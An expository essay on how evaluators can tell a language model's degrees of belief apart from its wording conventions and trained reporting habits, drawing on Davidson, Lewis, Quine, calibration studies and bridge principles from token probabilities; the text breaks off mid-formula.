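# Telling a language model's conventions of expression from its degrees of belief

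## What an expression of confidence can and cannot show

Large language models often qualify what they write. A model may answer that a drug is "probably" safe in pregnancy, or say it is 90% sure of a historical date when a user asks. The word "probably" could reflect how strongly the model believes the claim, how it uses the word, or a habit of hedging medical answers that it acquired in training. Researchers who test models try to tell these influences apart, which is difficult because the text shows only their combined effect.

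### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the process step by step. The program turns each token of the input into a list of numbers. A neural network passes these lists through many layers, and each layer revises them in the light of the other tokens. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. From the last layer the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

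$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $p_k$ is its token probability, the probability that the model assigns to it as the next piece of text. $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete.

The temperature at which a model's words are sampled can affect how confident it sounds. Suppose a model has three candidate tokens for the gap in "this is ___ true": "likely" with a logit of 2, "possibly" with 1 and "certainly" with 0. At a temperature of 1, it writes "likely" about 67% of the time. At 0.5, it does so about 87% of the time, although the network hasn't changed. Keeling and Street argue that a model's degrees of belief, if it has any, must lie in its weights, the adjustable numbers set by training, so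 a user's choice of temperature can only distort the evidence about them. They suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, as the least arbitrary choice. Even then, a single reported "90%" is one sample from several answers the model could have given.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights until it predicts the next token well across a vast collection of human text. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked. Both stages can affect how a model expresses doubt, since pretraining exposes it to how people use "likely" and post-training favours some styles of answer over others.

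### Belief and its measures

A proposition is what a sentence claims, apart from its wording. "Canberra is Australia's capital" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" express the same proposition. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some philosophers take credences to be real mental states that help to cause behaviour, while others take them to be numbers that an observer derives from an agent's choices. Keeling and Street think evaluators usually mean the mental states, and they judge it plausible but unproven that models have them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked the more modest question of whether an observer can infer one number from some of a model's responses and use it to predict the others. They found that this was possible for the most capable models they tested. On either view of credences, evaluators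 still face the problem of separating belief from wording.

A token probability is not itself a credence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a claim may have many paraphrases, each with a low probability, even when the claim itself is not in doubt. Deriving a credence in a proposition from token probabilities therefore requires a rule, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle.

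Calibration is a match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, slightly simplified, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its reports don't help tell the right answers from the wrong ones. They also warn that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated percentages are not, or the reverse.

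Researchers can also look inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it, as Millière and Buckner stress. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and watch the output. In steering, for example, they add a chosen vector, a list of numbers, to the activations and see how the answer changes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to read a model's internal estimate of its accuracy, then steers its stated confidence towards that estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, so the models had usable information about their own accuracy that their reports did not convey without steering.

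### Conventions, with and without a community

The standard analysis of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Roughly, a convention is a regularity that people keep to because others do, where some other regularity would have served as well. Americans drive on the right because other Americans do, and if the rest drove on the left, each would have reason to switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the definition from Lewis's 1969 book in five clauses. In some recurring situation:

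- everyone in a population conforms to the regularity;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- everyone would feel the same about some alternative regularity that is incompatible with the first.

All of this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

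Lewis applied the idea to language. On his account, a population uses a language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. Speakers try to say only what is true in it, and hearers believe what they hear. Because trust is a matter of belief rather than action, he revised the definition in 1975 to include regularities of belief as well. On this view, an English speaker who reserves "likely" for credences near 0.7 relies on hearers to understand the word the same way.

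This account is awkward to apply to a language model because its clauses about expectations, preferences and knowledge presuppose mental states of the kind in dispute. The philosopher Ruth Millikan requires much less. She defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce largely because there is a precedent for it, whether or not they have a reason to. If the precedent had been different, the copy would have been different too. Pretraining comes close to fitting this description. If the texts had used "likely" for even chances, the model presumably would as well. Post-training fits less neatly, since it favours responses for their ratings rather than because they copy a precedent.

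"Convention of expression" is looser than either notion. It is a stable rule linking a speaker's state to a form of words, such as using "likely" for credences near 0.7. The rule can have any origin, and a single speaker can have its own. Developers can deliberately train a model to follow one. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, on about 10,000 of its own arithmetic answers, each labelled with a confidence level. In one version the labels were five words from "lowest" to "highest", each covering a probability range of 0.2. Meaningless names worked slightly better as labels than these words, which suggests that ordinary English usage contributed little to the rule the model learned. *ConfTuner* (2025) similarly trains models to state percentages, with a penalty based on the gap between the stated percentage and the outcome, so a model with a 0.667 chance of being right should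 learn to write "67%".

Neither method establishes that the model uses a degree of belief to choose the label. In the GPT-3 experiment, the labels recorded the model's accuracy on each type of question. A model could learn to recognise hard types of question and attach the right word to them, which may or may not amount to reporting a belief.

### One report, three unknowns

A model's reported confidence, the number or phrase it gives when asked how sure it is, depends on its credence, its convention of expression and its reporting policy. A reporting policy is a tendency to assert, hedge or refuse for reasons other than credence, such as what training rewarded. An evaluator who sees only the report cannot work out all three from it.

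Suppose a model says "likely" of 100 claims, and 60 of them are true. The model is well calibrated if it uses "likely" to mean about 0.6 and its credence in each claim was 0.6, but badly overconfident if both figures were 0.85, and the words and hit rate don't show which is the case. Training may also have led the model to choose words that misrepresent its credence. Its credence may have been 0.6, which it would normally express as "possible", but it said "likely" because training rewarded assured answers. Or it may have been nearly certain which 60 claims were true and which 40 were false, but written "likely" every time because post-training taught it to hedge on that subject.

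Given the hit rate, at least one of these claims must be false: "likely" means 0.85, the model reports what it believes, and its beliefs are calibrated. Any two of them could still be true together.

A calibration score cannot show what probability a model means by "likely", because the evaluator must assign a number to the word before computing the score. Suppose a model calls 100 answers "likely" and 60 of them are true. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero if the evaluator assigns 0.6 to "likely", but 0.25 if the evaluator assigns 0.85. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), rises from 0.24 to about 0.30 on the same answers.

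Even when a model states its confidence as a percentage, it may not use the figure as its readers do. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small chat models that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It is hard to believe that "100%" expresses a credence of 1 in such a model. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models shifted their decision thresholds when the same problem was presented as a bet, a pair of error costs or a target probability. They suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites results indicating that stated confidence mimics the language of the training data and does not reflect the model's uncertainty at all.

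There is good evidence that reporting policies exist. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense repeat the observation that most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. If a model's credence in its best guess is 0.3, its expected score by that credence is 0.3 points for guessing and zero for admitting ignorance. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that, without special instructions, models gave highly decisive answers even when they were very uncertain by the study's own measure. Instructions to express uncertainty somewhat improved the match between the models' wording and their measured uncertainty. Such instructions contain no evidence about the question, so the change in wording probably came from the reporting policy rather than a change in belief.

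Policy and convention can be hard to tell apart. If a model writes "almost certain" whenever its credence is 0.6, to every user and on every subject, one evaluator may call this systematic exaggeration and another an unusual use of "almost certain". The case for a policy is stronger when the wording varies with something that should not matter. For example, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. This is not decisive, because a model might treat the source of an answer as evidence of whether it is correct.

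### Why calibration is not honesty

A user who knows that 60% of a model's "likely" claims come true can read the word as 0.6, at least for similar questions, without knowing whether it reflects a convention or a degree of belief. But many developers do not publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

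Honesty, by contrast, concerns the relation between what a model says and what it believes. Lin and colleagues define an honest model as one that can communicate everything it represents internally and will not misrepresent any of it. Smolin and Wilder note that deception means *knowingly* misleading someone. They also note that MASK, a test for lying in language models, assumes that evaluators can elicit a model's beliefs and judge its statements against them. An evaluator who misunderstands the model's convention for using "likely" may mistake an odd use of the word for a lie, or the reverse.

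Calibration does not show whether a model's stated confidence matches its degree of belief. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated speaker whose beliefs it does not share. *Truthful AI* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which a system assigns 90% to each of ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated, but the false statement may be the one it had reason to misstate. A model can also be honest without being calibrated. If it believes 100 claims to degree 0.85 and says "85%" for each, it is honest however many turn out to be false. Some work nonetheless treats honesty and calibration as the same property. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) evaluates honesty by whether a model's confidence matches its actual ability, as measured by correct answers. That is a reasonable aim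 for a product, but it does not compare the model's confidence with its beliefs.

Lin and colleagues thought imitation was unlikely to explain their results. GPT-3's strengths in arithmetic differ from people's, so copying human expressions of doubt would not have made it well calibrated. It also stayed moderately calibrated on types of question it had not been trained on. This is a fair argument against the view that the model copies human speakers, but a weaker one against the possibility that it has learned which questions it tends to get wrong and outputs a matching figure, without having any credence in the particular answer.

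To decide between the readings of the 100 "likely" claims, evaluators need evidence that bears differently on belief and on wording:

- Token probabilities, and the spread of answers over repeated trials, may show how firmly the model favours an answer without asking it to describe its confidence.
- A comparison of its uncertainty words with its percentages, and with human usage, shows how it uses its vocabulary.
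- The laws of probability require credences in a claim and its denial to add up to 1, so a credence of 0.85 leaves 0.15 for the denial and a credence of 0.6 leaves 0.4.
- A bet worth taking only above 0.7 should attract a model with a credence of 0.85 and put off one with 0.6, if it cares only about the expected payoff.
- Controlled experiments change the wording while the evidence stays fixed, or the evidence while the wording stays fixed.
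- Probes look for a state in the activations that tracks truth or confidence.
- Steering and similar interventions test whether that state produces the words.

Philosophers who study radical interpretation, the task of working out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together, doubt that even all of this evidence necessarily singles out one answer.

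## Why words alone do not fix both belief and meaning

The problem of separating what speakers believe from what their words mean is older than language models. The American philosophers W. V. O. Quine, Donald Davidson and David Lewis (whose definition of convention appears above) gave it its classic form by asking how anyone could come to understand a speaker without already knowing the speaker's beliefs or language.

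### A rabbit and an unknown language

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Donald Davidson* describes Quine's thought experiment of radical translation. A linguist visits people whose language no outsider knows. She can rely only on what the speakers do and what is happening around them. A rabbit runs past and a speaker calls out "Gavagai!" In his place she would have said something like "Look, a rabbit!", so she adopts that as a provisional translation and checks it on later occasions.

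The linguist's evidence for translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" fits other translations just as well. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, and a speaker who used "gavagai" for those would say it at the same moments. She could try to rule this out by asking whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but she would first have to translate "the same", and a different translation of that phrase would make the answers fit the rabbit-parts reading too. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right.

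That puzzle concerns what a word refers to. Davidson pointed out that the speaker may also be wrong about what is in front of him, and this possibility matters more for confidence reports.

### Two unknowns behind one sentence

Davidson's interpreter starts with the sentences a speaker holds true, which she can often identify from his behaviour without knowing what they mean. But whether he holds "Gavagai!" true depends on both what it means and what he believes is there, so Davidson called the attitude a "vector of two forces". The sentence might mean that a rabbit is present and he believes that one is, or it might mean that a cat is present and he mistakes rabbits for cats. He would call out on the same occasions either way.

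This creates a circle, because the interpreter needs the beliefs to find the meanings and the meanings to find the beliefs (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*). In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson accepts that a theory must therefore interpret a speaker's utterances and specify some of his beliefs at the same time.

A matching change in the assumed beliefs can cancel any one-to-one reshuffling of the assumed meanings. Let $M(s)$ be the proposition that an interpreter assigns to sentence $s$, and let $B$ be the set of propositions she takes the speaker to believe. She predicts that he holds $s$ true when $M(s)$ is in $B$. Let $\pi$ be any one-to-one reshuffling of propositions, such as one that swaps rabbits and cats throughout. If she replaces every meaning $M(s)$ with $\pi(M(s))$ and every belief in $B$ with its counterpart under $\pi$,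 her predictions stay the same.

The same thing happens with degrees. Suppose a model picks its uncertainty words strictly by its credence, so that the word for a claim is $g(c)$, where $c$ is the credence and $g$ is the convention of expression. Take any function $h$ that stretches or squeezes the scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order. A model with credence $h(c)$ and the convention $g(h^{-1}(\cdot))$ would write the same words, because

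$$g\big(h^{-1}(h(c))\big) = g(c).$$

If $h$ is the cube root, for example, these two interpretations agree on every answer:

| Word the model writes | Credence on the first interpretation | Credence on the second |
|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| "possible" | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| "likely" | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| "almost certain" | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Collecting more answers of the same kind would not help, because both columns predict all of them. The example also simplifies the evaluator's task by leaving out any reporting policy.

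### Lewis's problem of Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, put the question in its most general form: how could someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl work out, from those facts alone, what he believes and desires and what his sentences mean? The facts include Karl's history, his body's movements, the state of every particle in it and how he would react to anything that might happen. The answer must express his beliefs and desires both in his language and in ours. Lewis allowed beliefs to come in degrees, so a complete answer would list how strongly Karl believes each proposition at each time.

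Lewis was asking what makes it true that Karl believes one thing rather than another, not proposing a research method. He assumed that two people who were physically alike in every respect, including their history, could not differ in belief or meaning. His interpreter may look inside Karl's head, whereas Davidson's has only behaviour as evidence. Chalmers (2025) applies this contrast to AI systems in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Evaluators with full access to a language model can record every weight and activation, so they are closer to Lewis's imaginary interpreter than a psychologist could be, but they would still need principles that connect those numbers to beliefs.

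Lewis offered six, which he drew from common sense about persons and did not regard as independent of each other:

| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his evidence and training. |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, ideally by making it the option with the highest expected utility. |
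| Truthfulness | His attitudes fit a convention of speaking truthfully in his language. |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules. |
| Manifestation | What he can be brought to say normally expresses what he strongly believes. |
| Triangle | He believes a proposition to the same degree whether we state it in his language or in ours. |

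Some of these principles help with uncertainty words. Generativity counts against an interpretation on which "likely" means 0.6 in medicine and 0.85 in history, unless something in the model's behaviour calls for the complication. It does not help us choose between 0.6 everywhere and 0.85 everywhere, because the two rules are equally simple. A reporting policy threatens Manifestation, the principle that a speaker's words normally show what the speaker believes. Lewis made an exception for cases where Karl, the speaker being interpreted, has some special reason for deception or secrecy. A model that hedges because raters preferred hedged answers may have no such reason, yet its words would still fail to show what it believes.

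Lewis later wrote in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way". What a state of Karl's amounts to may depend on the role such states usually play in others of his kind. It isn't obvious what a language model's kind is. It could be the copies that run on the same weights, other models of the same design, or the people whose writing it learned from, and the choice could change what the model's states amount to.

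### How charity breaks the circle

An equation with two unknowns becomes solvable if one of them is held fixed. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, traces Davidson's use of this idea to the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had faced a similar problem in separating what people believe from what they want. Davidson held belief fixed by means of the principle of charity, the assumption that the speaker is largely rational and largely right. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, sets out the procedure that results:

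1. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true.
2. She looks for sentences that he holds true in some circumstances and not in others, and finds that he holds "Gavagai!" true when a rabbit is in view.
3. She infers, provisionally, that "Gavagai!" is true when a rabbit is in view.
4. She divides such sentences into words, assigns each word a role, and predicts when he will hold new sentences true.
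5. When a prediction fails, she either changes a meaning or decides that he has made a mistake, whichever makes better sense of him overall.

Charity has two parts. Coherence requires the speaker's beliefs to fit together logically, and correspondence requires his beliefs about his surroundings to be mostly correct. Neither requires him to agree with the interpreter about everything. Lewis's version is more careful because the interpreter attributes to the speaker the errors she would have made with his evidence and training.

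Coherence can help choose between the interpretations in the table of uncertainty words above. Suppose a model calls a claim "unlikely" and its denial "almost certain". On the first interpretation the two credences add up to 1, as they should, but on the second they add up to 1.43. A charitable interpreter would therefore reject the second, although other ways of stretching the scale would pass this check.

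Correspondence is more troublesome for an evaluator. If a model's "likely" claims come true 60% of the time, correspondence favours reading "likely" as 0.6, because that makes the model's beliefs match the facts. But this assumes that the model is well calibrated, so the evaluator can't then use the same answers to test for overconfidence.

Interpretation also depends on the speaker's surroundings. Davidson's interpreter and speaker both see the rabbit. A text-only model's surroundings are its prompt and, less directly, its training data, which contains novels, jokes and errors as well as facts. This makes it hard to work out what we would have believed in its place.

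Davidson thought charity was more than a useful assumption, because a creature that was wrong about nearly everything would have no beliefs or language to interpret. Ellis objects that this already assumes the mind is essentially open to interpretation, and he finds little independent support for that assumption in Davidson's writings. Evaluators don't need the stronger claim, since they can treat charity as a working hypothesis and drop it if it leads to poor predictions of a model's behaviour.

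Even with charity, more than one interpretation may remain. Ludwig points out that at the fifth step, one interpreter can attribute an error to the speaker where another assigns a different meaning. Davidson compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Ludwig doubts the comparison. It works for temperature because numbers have more structure than temperatures do, but the speaker's language may have just as much structure as the interpreter's.

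The comparison with temperature scales is also doubtful for credences of 0.6 and 0.85. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius changes no prediction, but changing a speaker's credence from 0.6 to 0.85 changes which bets we would expect them to accept. A speaker's choices provide a kind of evidence that the sentences they hold true do not, and Davidson eventually rebuilt his theory around that evidence.

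### Davidson's unified theory

Davidson came to philosophy of language from decision theory, the subject of much of his early work, including the 1957 book *Decision-Making: An Experimental Approach* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*). Decision theorists derive a person's degrees of belief and desire from their choices. But an experimenter who offers someone a bet on rain assumes that they both mean the same thing by "rain". If they don't, the experimenter attributes the person's credence to the wrong proposition. So decision theory presupposes an interpretation of the person's words, just as interpretation presupposes knowledge of the person's beliefs.

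Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) brings belief and meaning together in what he called a unified theory of thought, meaning and action. Its basic evidence is which of two sentences a speaker would prefer to be true. An interpreter could observe this preference without knowing what either sentence means.

The mathematics comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Ramsey had measured belief through gambles, which an interpreter could not describe to a speaker whose language she did not know. Jeffrey's theory needs no gambles. It gives each proposition a probability $P$ and a desirability $D$, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. Davidson applied the theory to sentences that the interpreter does not yet understand.

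The interpreter first looks for a word that joins sentences in the way "not both" does, which logicians write as $s \mid t$. This is a convenient start because "not", "and" and "or" can all be built from it. For instance, $s \mid s$ amounts to "not $s$", and $s \mid (s \mid s)$ is true whatever $s$ means. In Jeffrey's theory, a sentence that must be true ranks between any sentence and its denial in the speaker's preferences, unless the speaker is indifferent among all three. Suppose the speaker's preferences follow this pattern throughout for compounds built with some unfamiliar word, and the truth of those compounds depends only on the truth of their parts. The interpreter can then translate the word as "not both".

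**Comparing probabilities.** With the logical words in hand, she can recognise pairs of sentences that cannot both be true, such as "$s$ and $t$" and "$s$ and not $t$". For any such pair $A$ and $B$, Jeffrey's theory makes the desirability of "$A$ or $B$" an average, weighted by probability:

$$D(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,D(A) + P(B)\,D(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Suppose the speaker ranks $A$ and $B$ equally. The interpreter picks a third sentence, $C$, that is incompatible with both and ranks higher or lower. If the speaker is indifferent between "$A$ or $C$" and "$B$ or $C$", he must consider $A$ and $B$ equally probable, because $C$ shifts the average by the same amount in each case. With enough such comparisons, the interpreter can build numerical scales for both probability and desirability.

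**Calculating a credence.** She sets the desirability of a sentence that is bound to be true at zero, since it brings no news. Every sentence and its denial must then average out to zero, which gives

$$P(s) = \frac{D(\text{not } s)}{D(\text{not } s) - D(s)}.$$

If $D(s)$ is 2 and $D(\text{not } s)$ is −3, the speaker's credence in $s$ is −3 divided by −5, or 0.6. The interpreter now knows how strongly he believes a sentence that she still cannot translate. (In general, preferences of this kind leave some freedom in the choice of numbers, even for a perfectly consistent speaker.)

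The interpreter can now work out what the sentences mean by watching how the speaker's probabilities for them change with events. A sentence whose probability jumps when a rabbit appears is a good candidate for "There's a rabbit". She can also look at how much his credence in one sentence depends on his credence in another. This shows what he counts as evidence for what, which helps her interpret words that have no direct link to observation. She still needs charity, because she must assume that he usually notices the rabbits.

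An evaluator could follow this order to study a model's uncertainty words. She could first work out the model's credence in "The drug is safe" from its preferences, without asking how sure it is, and then see which credences go with the answers in which it writes "likely". The scale in the table above could no longer be stretched freely, because the preferences would constrain the credences separately. This method relies on the strong assumption that the model's preferences obey Jeffrey's axioms.

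### When preferences are unstable

The most obvious failure is a cycle of preferences. If a model prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, no desirabilities can represent its choices, because $D(A)$ would have to be greater than itself. The procedure then yields no credences, so the evaluator at least knows that something is wrong.

A preference that shifts with the wording can do more harm, since it may produce a credence that looks reasonable. In the example above, suppose a rephrased question lowers the measured value of $D(s)$ from 2 to 0.5 and leaves $D(\text{not } s)$ at −3. The calculated credence rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. The calculation does not show whether the model has become more confident or just reacted differently to the new phrasing. The shifting decision thresholds that Smolin and Wilder found in weaker models suggest this is a practical worry.

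Random sampling adds noise. If a model picks $A$ over $B$ in 55 runs out of 100, it may have a slight preference for $A$, or it may have no preference and the result may be due to chance. Running the comparison many more times would settle how often the model picks $A$, but the evaluator would still need a theory, which Jeffrey's axioms do not supply, of how that frequency relates to strength of preference.

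The formula for $P(s)$ also fails when the model is indifferent to whether $s$ is true. For example, a model may have no preference about whether a medieval battle took place in 1314 or 1315. Both desirabilities are then zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The evaluator would have to tie the answer to an outcome the model has a preference about, and to do that she needs to know its preferences.

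Training can also shape what a model says it prefers. If developers have taught it to reply that it has no preferences, or to favour whatever sounds kind, its replies reflect a reporting policy, as a trained hedge does. Choices with consequences are better evidence of preference than answers to questions about it, though training affects choices too.

People also break the axioms of decision theory, and Davidson required only that speakers be rational on the whole, so a few inconsistent choices would not make a model uninterpretable. But if a model's preferences are stable only within one question format, the credences an evaluator derives from them predict its behaviour in that format but perhaps not in others.

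### Does English supply the meanings?

An obvious objection is that a language model, unlike Quine's stranger, learned from an enormous amount of English, so when it writes "rabbit" it means what everyone else means by the word. On this view, we already know what the model's words mean and only have to find out what it believes.

Davidson would have rejected this even for people. Ellis reports that he considered the problem of interpretation "domestic as well as foreign", because two English speakers still need some reason to think they use their words alike. He later gave up the claim that all understanding requires radical interpretation, but he still regarded shared conventions as a convenience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, what a speaker means depends on the intention hearers can discern behind the words, and "English" names many overlapping individual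 ways of speaking.

Davidson was even more sceptical about computers. Alan Turing had proposed that a machine thinks if its typed answers are indistinguishable from a person's. Davidson replied that the answers might show a grasp of grammar, but an interpreter must see how the machine's responses relate to objects they can both observe to find out whether the answers mean anything. He wrote that Turing's test fails because "it does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed".

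Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, defends the opposite conclusion. He doubts that predicting text gives a model mental states about the world, but he uses two theories of meaning to argue that its words can have meaning anyway, because they belong to an existing language.

The first is Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans held that a community maintains a body of information around each name. Some people, the "producers", deal with the named person or thing directly and can add to that information. Others, the "consumers", pick up the name and use it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" and can still use it to talk about him. Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every name they use. Evans also required that consumers intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this condition.

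Grindrod's second theory is Ruth Millikan's, related to her view of convention described above. She holds that people keep reproducing a word because its effects are useful to speakers and hearers, and that its meaning comes from this history. No particular thought has to accompany each use. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has written nothing meaningful, because the history of the words played no part in producing the shapes. Grindrod argues that a model's output is different because training made the model sensitive to the patterns of use that explain why people choose those words.

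Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that meaning requires intentions. Suppose that Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Her hearers naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat, but most people would judge that she has said something false. What she had in mind settles the meaning of "bat". They extend the point from ambiguous words to language in general, since any string of letters could have had countless other meanings and a speaker must somehow pick out one set of conventions.

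They require only intentions that can be unconscious and quite undemanding, but argue that models lack even these. A model processes numerical codes for pieces of text and learns only to predict further codes. The word "bat" gets the same code whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. They call the apparent meaning of the model's output "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. They accept that people can gain knowledge from the text in this way.

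The argument about codes is weaker than it looks, because although "bat" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, the layers then adapt that list to the context. Grindrod explains that this adaptation was a main reason for moving to the present design. The internal state that leads a model to write "bat" can therefore differ between an answer about caves and one about cricket. This doesn't show that the model has an intention, but it removes one reason for thinking that it could not have one.

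In a second argument, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the people who wrote the training data had spoken English*, a language with the grammar of English but entirely different meanings. If the text had the same statistical patterns, they reason, training would produce the same weights and outputs. This is good evidence that nothing inside a model settles by itself what its words mean. The argument is weaker against the view that words inherit their meaning, because on that view a model trained on English* would inherit the meanings of English*. According to Ludwig, Davidson similarly thought that a creature with the same internal states in radically different surroundings would have radically different thoughts.

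Inheritance seems the better account of words such as "rabbit" and "Aristotle", where a public practice fixes the reference and a newcomer can join it. It is less convincing for words whose meaning varies with the occasion, such as "likely".

### What an inherited "likely" leaves open

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. They say the same of many other expressions, including modals such as "may" and "must". "Likely" comes in degrees, as "tall" does, and what counts as likely depends on the evidence the speaker has in view. Grindrod concedes that expressions of this type need much more work. Philosophers who explain them without appeal to intentions usually rely on gestures, tone of voice or shared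 surroundings, and a language model has little access to these.

Suppose that a model inherits the public meaning of "likely", and that in English the word indicates a better than even chance. This rules out using "likely" for a credence of 0.1, but allows both 0.6 and 0.85. Two people who share the word can start using it at different credences, just as they can disagree about whether a man of 180 cm is tall. Each speaker has a convention of expression within the limits set by the public language. A model learned from millions of writers whose conventions differed, and later training may have moved its own convention away from any of theirs.

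Millikan's theory also allows a word to have a function that it fails to perform on a given occasion. The function of "likely" might be to give hearers moderately high confidence in a claim. A model's "likely" could have that function because of the word's history, even if the model wrote it out of a habit of hedging and did not have a moderately high credence in the claim.

Percentages avoid the vagueness of words, since arithmetic fixes what "90%" means. But if a model answers "100%" to nearly everything, a reader still can't tell from the number how strongly the model believes any of its answers.

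If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, "likely" has no meaning in a model's output beyond what readers give it. A stable rule could still connect the word to some internal state. The needle of an old barometer points to "rain" when the air pressure is low, and people can learn what to expect from it without supposing that it intends anything. Evaluators could study a model's "likely" in the same way. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also hold that any beliefs a model has are about statistical relations between tokens. In that case, the state behind the word would not be a credence that the drug is safe, no matter how well it predicted the drug's safety.

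## From token probabilities to degrees of belief

An evaluator who distrusts a model's stated confidence can look instead at the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Suppose she asks, "Did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55. Its degree of belief that he did is not necessarily 0.55, because a model that was certain of the answer might also give "Yes" a low probability if it often said "Sure" instead.

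Keeling and Street give two reasons for thinking that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to models. First, their example, "The model is 75% sure that Fincher directed the film", is about a film and not about which token comes next, so it can't be shorthand for a token probability. Second, researchers want more than a useful number, since many say they want to train honest models. Keeling and Street also explain why it is plausible but unproven that models have credences. A model can find its way around a simulated space using text commands and then describe the layout. Degrees of belief about the space would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. They add that even if models do have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may give results that are generally false.

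### Three bridge principles

Suppose the network gives these probabilities for the first token of its answer to the Fincher question:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| all others | 0.08 |

Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such numbers into a credence. The simple bridge principle equates the credence in a proposition $X$ with the probability of "Yes", given a prompt $s_X$ that asks the model to affirm or deny $X$:

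$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

The rule that equates the model's credence with its probability of answering "Yes" gives 0.55 here. The rule fails because "Sure", "Absolutely" and a lower-case "yes" also affirm the claim. If training led the model to say "Sure" in half the cases where it now says "Yes", its credence by this rule would fall by half.

The additive bridge principle adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean the same as "Yes", a set written $C_{\text{Yes}}$:

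$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

This rule gives the claim a credence of 0.65, and a preference for "Sure" over "Yes" no longer matters. But it gives the denial a credence of 0.15, so the two add up to only 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is on tokens that neither affirm nor deny the claim, including irrelevant ones such as Keeling and Street's examples, "triangle" and "Basingstoke".

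The normalised bridge principle ignores everything except affirmations and denials:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

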